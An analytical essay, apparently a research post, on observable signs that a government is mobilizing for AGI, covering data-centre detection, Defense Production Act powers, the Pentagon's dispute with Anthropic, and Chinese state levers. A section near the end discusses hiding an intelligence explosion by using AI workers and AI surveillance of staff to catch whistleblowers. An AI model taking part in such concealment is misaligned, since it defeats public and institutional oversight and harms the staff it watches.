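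Anyone who checks the right area can see cleared land for a new site of 100 MW or more within weeks, and should be able to identify it as a data centre from its cooling equipment before it opens, perhaps a year or more later. A converted building gives much less warning. The company now called SpaceXAI opened the first Colossus in just over four months by using an empty factory. Standard Amazon data centres can be harder to identify because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Nobody is checking everywhere, and Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI compute. Even after a site is found, learning that the state is using it for AGI could take years longer, as with Dimona.

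A search that finds nothing is some evidence against a hidden site, and the evidence is stronger if the search was likely to find a real one. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suggests that a huge military complex near the Chinese capital may hide an AI data centre. He found no public evidence of large-scale computing there, but he describes his review as preliminary and non-specialist, and notes that a covert programme would hide the evidence. If a search like his had a 50% chance of finding a real data centre and no chance of a false alarm, finding nothing should lower the estimated probability of a data centre there from 10% to about 5%.

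### Whose work runs inside?

A data centre's exterior reveals little about what its computers are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that satellite images are unlikely even to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. The companies that own the sites often rent them to AI labs on secret terms, and a single site can run many customers' jobs at once. Elon Musk's AI company, for example, built Colossus 1 to train its own models. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic, a competitor, as the user, and that change need not have been visible from above.

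A state could become the site's user just as quietly. The site's electricity meter readings would help a little, because training and serving customers produce different patterns of power use, but they wouldn't show who had ordered the training. Commercial changes would be better evidence. A lab that lost much of its compute might delay a model, limit its customers' usage, or hurry to rent capacity elsewhere. A cloud company might stop selling space at a site it had just finished.

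Suppose outsiders learned that one government customer had taken most of the capacity at a frontier-scale site. The chance of seeing this might be 35% if the government were mobilizing for AGI and 5% if it were not, since it could perhaps want the capacity for code-breaking or weapons research. That is a likelihood ratio of 7, which would raise a 10% estimate that the government is mobilizing to about 44%. Another gigawatt data centre in Texas should hardly change the estimate.

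### What a protected site would look like

A government that treated AGI as a weapon would want a site that foreign agents couldn't sabotage or steal from. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists about what this would take, and on a tour of a working data centre with former special forces soldiers. One soldier described an attack costing under $20,000 that would disable a key component. The centre's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris conclude that the United States would need a new site designed to be secure from the start, because existing centres depend on equipment that is hard to secure afterwards.

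Much of that equipment comes from abroad. Harris and Harris report that most transformer substations contain Chinese parts that could serve as back doors for sabotage. The Taiwanese company ASPEED makes about 70% of the small controller chips that monitor servers and keep working even when the server is off. Harris and Harris want American replacements, with government purchase guarantees to create demand. To guard against spying from outside the building, such as inferring secrets from a machine's power use or emissions, they recommend a completely isolated network, regular inspection of devices and deliberate electrical noise.

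| Security need | What outsiders might see | Common rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Protect outdoor power and cooling equipment | walls or covers around transformers; flight restrictions overhead | a company's fear of drones or sabotage |
| Avoid Chinese components | tenders that require American or allied parts; purchase guarantees | industrial policy |
| Use trusted builders | job notices for electricians with clearances | any classified building |
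| Isolate the network | few new fibre-optic connections for the site's size | a classified cloud region |
| Block emissions | shielded, windowless halls; a wide empty margin inside the fence | any classified building |
| Inspect devices and staff | search buildings at the gates; slow deliveries | theft prevention |

A data centre's network connection may be the most telling of these signs. A commercial data centre earns money by serving customers over the internet, so its owner wants plenty of fibre. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a narrow connection would make them slow to steal. A gigawatt of AI chips with hardly any outside connection would once have been hard to explain as anything but a secret training site. Now it could also be an ordinary part of Amazon's government expansion, whose classified regions are isolated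 too.

Equipment orders are likely to be the earliest sign. Transformers and other large components can take years to arrive, so a government that wanted secure ones would have to order them well before it cleared any land. Harris and Harris suggest watching Chinese suppliers as well. If deliveries of transformers and generators to American data centres slowed without explanation, China might be diverting the equipment to its own sites. They concede that buyers would probably blame high demand. That would usually be the correct explanation while American companies are building at the present rate.

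## Emergency industrial orders and compulsion of companies

If the United States government wants electrical transformers sooner than other buyers, it can order the factory to serve it first instead of outbidding them. Congress created this power in the Defense Production Act of 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Presidents use some parts of the Act constantly and have hardly used others in seventy years, so an invocation of the Act is a weak indicator unless the observer knows which power the president used.

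### What the Act lets a president do

The first group of powers, Title I, covers priorities and allocation. Under a priority, a company must accept a government order and fill it ahead of others. Allocation lets the president decide how scarce materials, services and facilities are divided among users. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War. Allocation could in principle cover cloud computing, but Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that governments have barely used it since the 1950s. An order dividing up the country's AI chips would therefore be very unusual.

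Title III provides money through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, and commitments to buy. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the Act since fiscal year 2020. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone, of which $18.8 billion is for chemicals, strategic materials and munitions. The other $11.6 billion exceeds the $10 billion minimum for a state AGI effort, so the detailed budget lines are worth reading.

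Funding under the Act is still a poor indicator of mobilization for AGI. In October 2026 the administration offered up to $150 million of it to oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general-purpose way to subsidize favoured industries. A federal guarantee to buy American-made transformers, which Harris and Harris recommend for a secure AI site, would look much like the help for refineries.

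Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets officials demand information from companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used this power to make developers report on training runs, safety tests and the protection of model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A new reporting requirement would let officials see what labs were training without giving them control over it.

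The other power lets competitors make voluntary agreements under government sponsorship, with a defence against antitrust suits. It is the closest thing in American law to an existing basis for Aschenbrenner's consortium, in which the labs merge "voluntarily". Before officials can sponsor such an agreement, the president has to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. Trump made a finding in those words on 11 June 2026, as The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reported. It concerned munitions, which The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) linked to the war with Iran. A similar finding about frontier AI would be a strong early sign of mobilization, since labs don't need antitrust protection to sell models to the Pentagon. But they might want it to share safety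 research, so analysts would need to read the agreement to see what it covers.

### A law that runs for weeks at a time

The Act is in force in early December 2026, but most of it expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. A stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on 2 September extended the deadline from 30 September (Congressional Record, 2026). Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count, so another short extension would be routine. However, Congress let the Act lapse in October and November 2025.

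A lapse in the Defense Production Act stops agencies from issuing new rated contracts, though they can arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists the section on voluntary agreements among the few that never expire, so a lapse would not stop a consortium organized under such an agreement.

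A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 and limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. If it became law, a president would need a declared emergency to put AI orders first, and outsiders could watch for the declaration as an additional indicator. However, the national energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025 might meet this requirement, in which case no new declaration would be needed.

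### How an order jumps the queue

The Pentagon marks its orders DO or DX. A DO order takes precedence over unrated commercial orders, and a DX order takes precedence over both. These priorities apply only if the supplier would otherwise miss the required delivery date.

Suppose a factory finishes two large transformers a month and has 24 unrated orders waiting. A new commercial buyer would wait just over a year. If the Pentagon places a DO order for delivery in two months, the factory has to move it ahead of unrated orders, and each buyer behind it gets a transformer about two weeks later than planned. If a navy shipyard's DO orders already filled the next three months, the factory couldn't displace them for another DO order. It would have to decline the two-month date and offer the earliest one it could meet. It would, however, have to schedule a DX order ahead of the shipyard's orders if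 that were needed to deliver on time.

The rating also passes down the supply chain. SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a chipmaker's guide for its suppliers, tells them to put the rating on their own orders for parts they need to fill a rated order. Wilful violation can bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A single rated data centre could therefore delay deliveries of steel, switches and cooling equipment to many commercial buyers. It could also delay chips that Nvidia sells in the United States, but an American rating has no legal force over the Taiwanese factories that make most of them.

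Rated orders are very common. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025) found that the agencies it examined placed over 2.5 million priority ratings in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or about 357,000 a year. Most were presumably the Pentagon's, since one of its agencies, the Defense Logistics Agency, manages over 300,000 rated orders for goods ranging from food and clothing to jet fuel, according to its *The Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)*. The Pentagon puts DO ratings on the vast majority of its contracts (Department of Defense, 2022). If it bought AI chips for any reason, the order would almost certainly be DO-rated, so an observer who knew about the purchase would learn nothing more from the rating.

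DX ratings are rare, and only the Secretary of Defense can approve one. Programmes that have held them include Trident missile submarines, the B-2 bomber, missile-warning satellites and the president's aircraft. Most of these serve nuclear deterrence or the survival of the government in a war. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project and recommended a DX rating for items in the AI "ecosystem". That rating would give AI hardware the same priority as nuclear submarines, ahead of nearly everything else the armed forces buy.

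Perhaps 15% of mobilizing governments and 1% of others would visibly give frontier AI training a DX rating. Seeing such a rating would therefore raise a 10% estimate of mobilization to about 63% (a likelihood ratio of 15), while not seeing one would lower it only to about 9%. An observer would have to check what the rating covered, because a DX rating for AI-guided interceptors would concern missile defence rather than AGI. The public listing might also not reveal that a programme involves AI. One DX programme appears in public rules only as "Program 341", and an AI project could have a similar name. Suppliers would then know that some customer had priority over the shipyards but not why, much as wartime suppliers did when the Manhattan Project used its top ratings.

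### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The best-known threat to use the Act on an AI company concerned how the government could use the company's model, not queues. The Pentagon's contract for Anthropic's model, Claude, had accepted the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

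On Tuesday 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until Friday evening to agree. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* reported that the Pentagon was threatening either to cut ties with the company and declare it a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt Claude to the military's needs. Claude was then the only model the military used for its most sensitive work. "We need them and we need them now," a defence official told Axios. Rozenshtein pointed out that the threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military and the second implied that it was indispensable.

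Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation under a separate statute while it heard the case.

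There is no public sign that the Pentagon ever issued an order under the Act. The Congressional Research Service's August overview lists minerals and energy among the second Trump administration's uses of the Act and mentions no order to an AI company. The NSA has reportedly used Mythos, and Anthropic signed the White House Accord in September, so the government's break with the company was never complete.

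### Access to a model, and making a new one

The legal strength of the threat depended on what the Pentagon was asking for. If it only wanted to use Claude ahead of other customers, the priority power clearly covered that, because agencies already place rated orders for software and IT services.

Claude without the contractual restrictions is a harder case. The government could argue that it would be buying the same model, with the same weights, on different terms, and that the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as seem necessary. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service, and that nobody can buy Claude without them. The regulations also let a supplier reject a rated order from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors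 the government in this argument.

The government's case is weakest for forced retraining. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the regulations let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department says otherwise. Some agencies have argued that the Act can compel companies to make new products. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, replies that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant that. The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical when officials claim vast powers under vague statutes, and it used that reasoning to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

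The government does have a textual argument, because the Act's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item. Its legal position would also be stronger than the FBI's in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on a much older law that gave no specific power over production, and one magistrate judge refused to order Apple to help. Anthropic could add a free speech claim, arguing that choosing how to train a model is an editorial decision, but courts haven't settled whether it is.

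The Defense Production Act is poorly suited to a state AGI effort. Officials would have to order a lab to train a model that doesn't exist yet, probably several times, and each order would risk a lawsuit. The government would do better to negotiate a contract with the lab or seek a new statute. An amendment that explicitly lets the president order AI development, or a Commerce Department rule that removes companies' right to refuse unfamiliar work, would therefore be a much stronger sign of mobilization than a speech that invokes the Act.

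The threat of an order may be enough to make a company comply. A company that ignores an order risks criminal penalties, so its lawyers would probably advise it to comply under protest and go to court at once. Baker notes that officials can sometimes get what they want in consultations just because the power exists. If a lab agreed during consultations, no order would be published, and outsiders might learn of the agreement only from a changed contract or a leak.

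### Why this looks like a quarrel over terms

The dispute is weak evidence of mobilization for AGI, because none of the reported demands were about making the next model more capable. Forcing the lab to retrain its model would have been a step towards the government deciding what the lab builds, but the purpose was to remove refusals.

The outcome suggests the same thing. A government that needed Anthropic's researchers to reach AGI would be unlikely to tell its agencies to stop dealing with the company. The government might have meant to make an example of Anthropic and work with more compliant labs, and OpenAI's quick agreement somewhat supports this. But that explanation requires evidence that officials then asked OpenAI or xAI to train something new for the state, and so far there is none. The likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

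The episode matters more as a reason to expect mobilization later. Before February 2026, it was unclear whether an American defence secretary would threaten a leading AI company with compulsory production during a contract dispute. An administration that made that threat over two usage restrictions might go further if it believed it was losing a race.

### Electricity and permits

Emergency electricity orders are more common, and AI companies often benefit from them. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Secretary can order a power plant to run during an emergency, usually for up to 90 days at a time. Since May 2025, the Energy Department has repeatedly used this authority to keep old plants open past their planned closing dates, starting with the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. Officials have justified the orders partly by citing growing demand, including from data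 centres. But the extra power goes to the whole grid, and an administration that favoured coal would have wanted the plants open anyway.

During a winter storm in January 2026, the department used the same power to let grid operators call on backup generators at data centres as a reserve for other customers. In a crash programme, the government would probably do the opposite and keep a training site supplied while other customers lost power. An emergency order that put one named AI site ahead of a city would be strong evidence that the state cared about that site's work in particular.

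An executive order of July 2025 speeds up federal permit reviews for data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand or cost at least $500 million, and offers federal land to some of them. Any company with a large enough project can qualify, so this is industrial policy. If the government waived environmental law for a single site on national security grounds and classified its reasons, that would be harder to explain as industrial policy.

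### Seizure and the steel case

The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. On 8 April 1952, with a strike about to stop steel production during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills without relying on a statute. The owners sued immediately, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no such power, since Congress had not granted it and had earlier declined to. The government returned the mills.

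Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has been the most influential. He wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. A president who seized a frontier lab today would probably be in the weakest position, because Congress once granted a general requisition power and then let it expire.

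Under a narrower power that survives in Selective Service law, the president may take over a company's plant if the company refuses a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorized for the armed forces. Nobody has tested whether this power covers a company whose product is a set of model weights. The Constitution would also require compensation, and Congress would have to vote for the money. According to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026), Bloomberg valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, which is more than a third of the Senate's proposed defence budget for 2027.

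Seizure of a company would be a clear indicator but a late one, because a government would have tried contracts and threats long before. The seizure would become public within hours, and the owners would sue within days. Owners who welcomed a takeover, perhaps because their company was failing, wouldn't sue, but in that case the government would more likely be trying to rescue the company than to mobilize for AGI.

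### China's legal means

Chinese law gives the state much broader power over companies than American law does. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets authorities requisition civilian property and assign production to companies once the country's leaders declare a mobilization, with compensation afterwards. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support intelligence work. The internet regulator can also refuse or delay the registration that public chatbots need. A Chinese company could not expect a court to overrule the leadership on national security the way the US Supreme Court overruled Truman.

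A formal mobilization order in China would be a dramatic sign, but it would probably mean that the government expected a war. Officials usually have easier ways to influence companies. Many private companies have Communist Party committees. State funds hold 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, with rights that can include a board seat. Regulators summon executives for what they call interviews. State banks, local governments and chip suppliers can help or hinder a lab's growth.

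Government instructions to companies can leave little public record, as two Financial Times reports from 2025 show. In August, the newspaper reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried, but ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training. In September, the newspaper reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In both cases, outsiders learned of the instruction from unnamed sources. The DeepSeek case comes quite close to mobilization because officials tried to influence how a frontier lab trained its next model, but they seem to have wanted to help Huawei, and the attempt delayed the model.

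Finding no order in China is almost no evidence against mobilization. Suppose the Chinese government would publish a recognizable order to AI companies with 5% probability if it were mobilizing and 1% probability if it were not. Finding none would then lower a 10% estimate that it is mobilizing to about 9.6%.

Company behavior is more revealing. An observer can look for decisions that make no commercial sense, such as a lab dropping a profitable product to work on something it won't describe, or rivals lending each other chips and staff. Such decisions are more suspicious if several companies make them within weeks of each other. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and the AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so all three have to explain large changes in spending or business to investors. DeepSeek has no public shareholders, so a request from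 Beijing to its founder could stay private.

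## Which indicators appear early and which stay hidden

Officials can make requests of a lab's founder on the day the government decides to mobilize. Such a conversation needs no funding and leaves no public record. The construction of a large data centre is easy to see, but by then the effort is well under way. Most other indicators fall between these two in timing and visibility, and an observer with limited time needs to know which to check first.

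### The ranking

The table rates thirteen indicators on timing and visibility. Timing is how long after the decision a trace first exists, which may be long before anyone finds it. Visibility is the chance that a reader of open sources would notice the trace within six months if the government took that step. High means above 50%, medium means 10% to 50%, and low means below 10%. All the ratings are judgements, and the "Basis" column shows whether each one rests on a past case or is inferred from how laws, markets and vetting work.

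| Indicator | Time after decision | Visibility | Basis | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings of leaders and lab chiefs | days to weeks | Low | Past case: Roosevelt's briefing in 1941 | Few people attend, and they have reason to keep quiet |
| Requests for silence on a subject | weeks | Medium | Past cases: uranium papers; the 2026 cryptography pause | There may be no written order, but frustrated staff talk |
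| Antitrust protection for labs that cooperate | 1 to 3 months | High | Inferred from the munitions finding of June 2026 | The labs need a defence they can show a court |
| Change to an existing lab contract | 1 to 3 months | Low | Past case: the Pentagon's 2025 AI contracts | The terms stay private unless somebody sues or leaks |
| Orders for secure transformers and other slow parts | 1 to 6 months | Low | Inferred from delivery times | Suppliers know, but other buyers blame high demand |
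| Exception for a new programme in a stopgap spending law | 1 to 6 months | High | Inferred from budget rules | The text is public and contains few exceptions |
| Compute taken from a lab's customers | 3 to 9 months | Medium | Inferred from how labs share out chips | Customers notice delays but not the cause |
| Clearances for core training staff | 3 to 12 months | Medium | Inferred from vetting times | Job notices can reveal the requirement before vetting ends |
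| Top priority ratings | 9 to 11 months | Low | Past case: the Manhattan Project | Suppliers see them and have no reason to think of AGI |
| Land and construction | 6 to 12 months | High for the site, low for its purpose | Past cases: Oak Ridge, Dimona | Neighbours and satellites see the work from outside |
| Researchers who drop out of sight | 6 to 12 months | Medium for hundreds, low for dozens | Inferred; wartime physicists are a partial precedent | Small numbers look like chance |
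| Large appropriation | 1 to 2½ years | High if open, low if hidden | Past case: the bomb money of 1944 | Congress has to vote for it, perhaps under a vague heading |
| Compulsory order or seizure | over a year | High | Past case for visibility: the steel mills in 1952; timing inferred | The owners sue within days |

Cost explains most of the pattern. Expensive steps come late because someone has to find the money first, and they are visible because the money pays for land, equipment and workers. Cheap steps can come early and stay hidden because they need only a few people who already trust one another.

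Antitrust protection for labs and an exception in a stopgap spending law would both appear early and be visible. A lab accused of colluding with its competitors has to show a court the agreement that protects it, and Congress has to publish its spending laws. Either would be valuable evidence, but an observer who finds neither has learned very little, because a government that wanted secrecy would manage without them.

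A regular publication that suddenly stops can also be an early, visible sign. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal unit that tests AI models, had published more than forty evaluations. In June 2026 the White House told it to stop, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which relies on a Wall Street Journal report. The news came out within about a week of the executive order that made model testing partly secret. The halt applied to tests of finished models, and security regulation explains it at least as well as mobilization does. Still, outsiders who know what an agency normally publishes can quickly notice when it stops.

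Past cases probably make secret programs look easier to discover than they are. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that the public wouldn't know about any nuclear weapons work that a state had hidden well enough. It also gives two reasons why such secrets may be rare. States have a reason to announce their nuclear weapons, because a weapon can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it, and of the ten states widely thought to have acquired them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to do so. New leaders also sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. The deterrence argument applies poorly to AGI, because a state could use a very capable model for hacking, research or planning without telling anyone, and might benefit more by keeping it secret.

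### Could a large AI project stay secret?

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that secrecy may be futile, because a project to build superintelligence would need so much compute that rivals monitoring energy use would notice. Those rivals would also track the movements of well-known researchers. A popular version of the argument holds that no such project can exist yet, because the best-known researchers are still at their usual jobs.

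People who think secrecy is feasible point to cover stories, compartments and small, slow projects. Cover stories have the best record, since Biopreparat's worked for about fifteen years. They may also be easy to arrange for AI. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found that hiding a data centre under the sea is feasible but awkward, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance. An ordinary industrial building is a much easier disguise, because its deliveries and staff don't attract attention. Compartments also work for a time, and helped hide China's chipmaking prototype for most of a year.

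The case for a small, slow project is weaker. Parshall considers a state that hides its chips in groups of 16 and has two years to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations, about a quarter of the largest run known in mid-2025. It would need about 130 hosts. Some 235,000 American sites could hide such a group, but fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one group. Outsiders can't inspect anything, but splitting up the chips still helps them because every host adds people who know about the project. The model would also be behind the frontier when training began and further behind when it finished.

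In the United States, the people and chips are already inside a few companies, at well-known locations. The government wouldn't have to gather them somewhere new, as most of this dispute assumes a state must. The researchers could keep their jobs, the data centres could keep their owners, and the only change would be who chooses the next training run. Watching for missing researchers and unexplained power use would then reveal nothing, and the state wouldn't need a disguised factory because the company's ordinary business would hide the project.

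Whether the arrangement stayed secret would then depend on how many people knew about it. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of telling a reporter, independently of the others. With 30 people, the chance that at least one talks within a year is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. With 300 it is about 95%. Officials who wanted to direct a lab would have to tell its chief executive, some research leaders and a few security staff. Hundreds of engineers would know what they were training, but they wouldn't need to know who had chosen it.

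AI could further reduce the number of people who need to know about a secret project. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether a company could hide an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and improve very quickly. A handful of scientists might direct thousands of AI workers, and managers can record everything these workers do and erase their memories afterwards. The company could also use these systems to watch its human staff for signs of whistleblowing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that a secret project needs both compute and human experts until models are good enough at AI research, after which it needs only compute.

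The essay on secret intelligence explosions acknowledges that training may need feedback from customers, that investors want to see products, and that foreign spies may find out anyway. It rates a secret intelligence explosion as somewhat unlikely but plausible. A state could ease the investor problem by funding the work, though more officials would then have to know.

The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* expects something close to a secret arrangement between a lab and the White House. It guesses that three to nine months typically pass between a capability first existing and its public announcement, and predicts that the leaders of an AGI project would try to lengthen this gap. They would also have a selfish reason to tell the president, who might shut the project down after learning of it from a whistleblower but would see the whistleblower as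 a traitor if already informed. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because any of them could leak the secret.

The cryptography pause of 2026 soon reached the press, which is evidence against assuming that a mobilization for AGI would stay hidden. But the pause stopped people's work at several companies, which gave them a reason to complain. Researchers whose lab suddenly received more chips would have less reason to talk to the press.

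A new national laboratory for AGI would therefore be hard to hide from China or the press for a year. But a government could plausibly direct one existing lab for six months to a year without the public knowing, which is longer than the 100-day training run that Berg and Ho assumed.

### Three paths and their first traces

| Path | First trace | Second trace | Third trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open US programme | a signed order that gives one official a technical goal (days to weeks) | a stopgap exception or emergency budget request (1 to 4 months) | antitrust protection, or contracts for frontier training (3 to 6 months) |
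| Secret US arrangement with existing labs | leaks about private meetings, or an unexplained contract change (1 to 3 months) | clearances for training staff, or silence on one part of training (3 to 9 months) | limits on customers while the lab's computing capacity grows (3 to 9 months) |
| Chinese effort through private firms | chips diverted to one or two labs (1 to 6 months) | labs that drop profitable products or stop releasing weights (3 to 9 months) | staff from rival firms at one state laboratory (6 to 12 months) |

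These timings are inferences, since no government is known to have taken any of the three paths.

An open American programme would begin with an announcement, because the government would want to attract staff and impress China. A government can announce a programme without committing money to it, so funding is the better test. The Genesis Mission had a signed order and a responsible official, but Congress still rejected the White House's budget request for the office behind it. Contracts for frontier training would remove most of the remaining doubt if they let officials decide what the labs train.

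A secret arrangement would leave weaker traces, and each has an innocent explanation. Lab leaders often visit Washington, and a shortage of compute for customers may only mean that a new product is popular. The essay on secret intelligence explosions mentions that outsiders could estimate how much compute a lab's customers use and subtract it from the lab's total to see how much is left over. It describes this as unlikely to work, because outsiders know neither figure well and a lab can switch customers to smaller models that use less compute. Finding all three traces at the same lab within a few months would be much more suspicious than finding one at each of three labs.

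The first signs of a Chinese effort would probably involve chips, because they are scarce in China and officials already influence who gets them. Travel limits and advice to use Chinese hardware already exist, so only a sharp change in either would suggest mobilization. Odd commercial decisions would become visible sooner at listed companies than at DeepSeek. A joint team at a state laboratory would be stronger evidence than such a change or an odd commercial decision, but officials could hide it for months by leaving the researchers' names on their old employers' websites.

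### When the government has the same list

Officials can read lists of indicators too, and may hide the signs they expect others to watch. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his memoirs that scientists leaving Princeton for Los Alamos were told to buy their train tickets elsewhere, because a rush of passengers to New Mexico would look odd at such a small station. Feynman reasoned that if everyone else obeyed, one ticket would do no harm, so he bought his in Princeton. The physicists had already been shipping crates of equipment to the same destination for weeks, and the clerk learned from his purchase who they were for.

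A government can suppress some indicators with little effort. It can leave staff names on websites, let researchers publish old work, write vague job notices and brief people orally. It is harder to hide hardware being delivered or used. Compute uses electricity whoever controls it, and chips the state is using can't serve customers at the same time.

Evasion weakens an indicator even when it only sometimes succeeds. Suppose, as before, that outsiders would see clearances for core training staff in 25% of cases where a government is mobilizing and 2% of cases where it isn't. Seeing them raises the estimated probability of mobilization from 10% to about 58%. If half of the mobilizing governments that would have shown this sign learn to hide it, the 25% falls to 12.5%, and seeing the sign raises the estimate to only about 41%. If some governments that aren't mobilizing also stage the sign to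 impress a rival, so that it appears in 6% of those cases, the estimate rises to only about 19%.

Governments have reasons to fake progress, as Khrushchev did with missiles. A lab could also fake leaks. A commenter on the essay about secret intelligence explosions suggested that a company worried about whistleblowers should constantly arrange false alarms so that nobody believes the real one. There is no good evidence that any lab has done this, but ordinary hype may also make people less likely to believe a real alarm.

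A public list is still useful, because avoiding one indicator often makes another more likely. If the state leaves researchers in their jobs so that nobody notices them disappear, more of their colleagues may work out what is going on. If it uses existing data centres instead of building new ones, customers lose capacity. An observer should therefore pair indicators that trade off in this way and give more weight to the ones that are hardest for a government to suppress. It may also help to keep a few of the easier ones unpublished, such as the exact names on a list of 200 researchers.

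### How secrets still get out

Insiders are the most promising source of information about covert projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* judges that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that people inside such a project may themselves fear the technology. It suggests that states could pay legitimate whistleblowers, but concedes that this may look like paying citizens to betray their countries. Both works assume that a treaty forbids the project and that inspectors want to hear about it. But an American who revealed a classified programme that her president had approved would probably face prosecution.

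People might not believe her either, because they have heard so many inflated claims about AI that a post announcing a breakthrough would sound like marketing. She would be more credible with outputs from the model's own research, logs of it working unaided, or enough internal correspondence to be hard to forge. To show that the state was involved, she would also need a record of an official's instruction.

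Journalists have been the fastest source of information about AI policy. On 4 August 2026 White House staff briefed companies on the unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described parts of it the same day. The framework covers only closed models, limits which employees can use a model during the 30-day review, and requires detailed logs of access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This timing is mild evidence against mobilization, because a government that wanted to direct training would ask to see models early.

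The next leak may be harder to get. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the framework would probably include rules on confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure. But companies that lose business to a secret arrangement have a strong reason to talk about it, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the smaller labs the White House left out were unhappy about being excluded.

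Suppliers can reveal an order for new hardware, though seldom its purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that TSMC dominates the packaging of those chips. A state that wanted a million extra chips would have to go through these companies, and other buyers would wait longer. If the state used chips that a lab already had, the suppliers would see no new order.

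Courts are slower, but they can force officials to disclose facts they want to keep secret. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request federal records and sue if an agency doesn't hand them over. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) recounts that the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. By mid-September the group had 132 pages, nearly all redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages revealed little except that the White House's science director and its chief technology officer had taken part.

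The government's next response released no records but was more informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index, dated 30 October, of the 30 documents officials withheld. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Most of the other records are messages telling labs which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release, and the earliest is from 25 June. So officials were already clearing partners five weeks before the framework was finished. The index also shows that the government now claims a national security exemption for the framework, which covers only classified material. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) had reported in August that the framework was not classified, so either that was wrong or officials classified some of it later.

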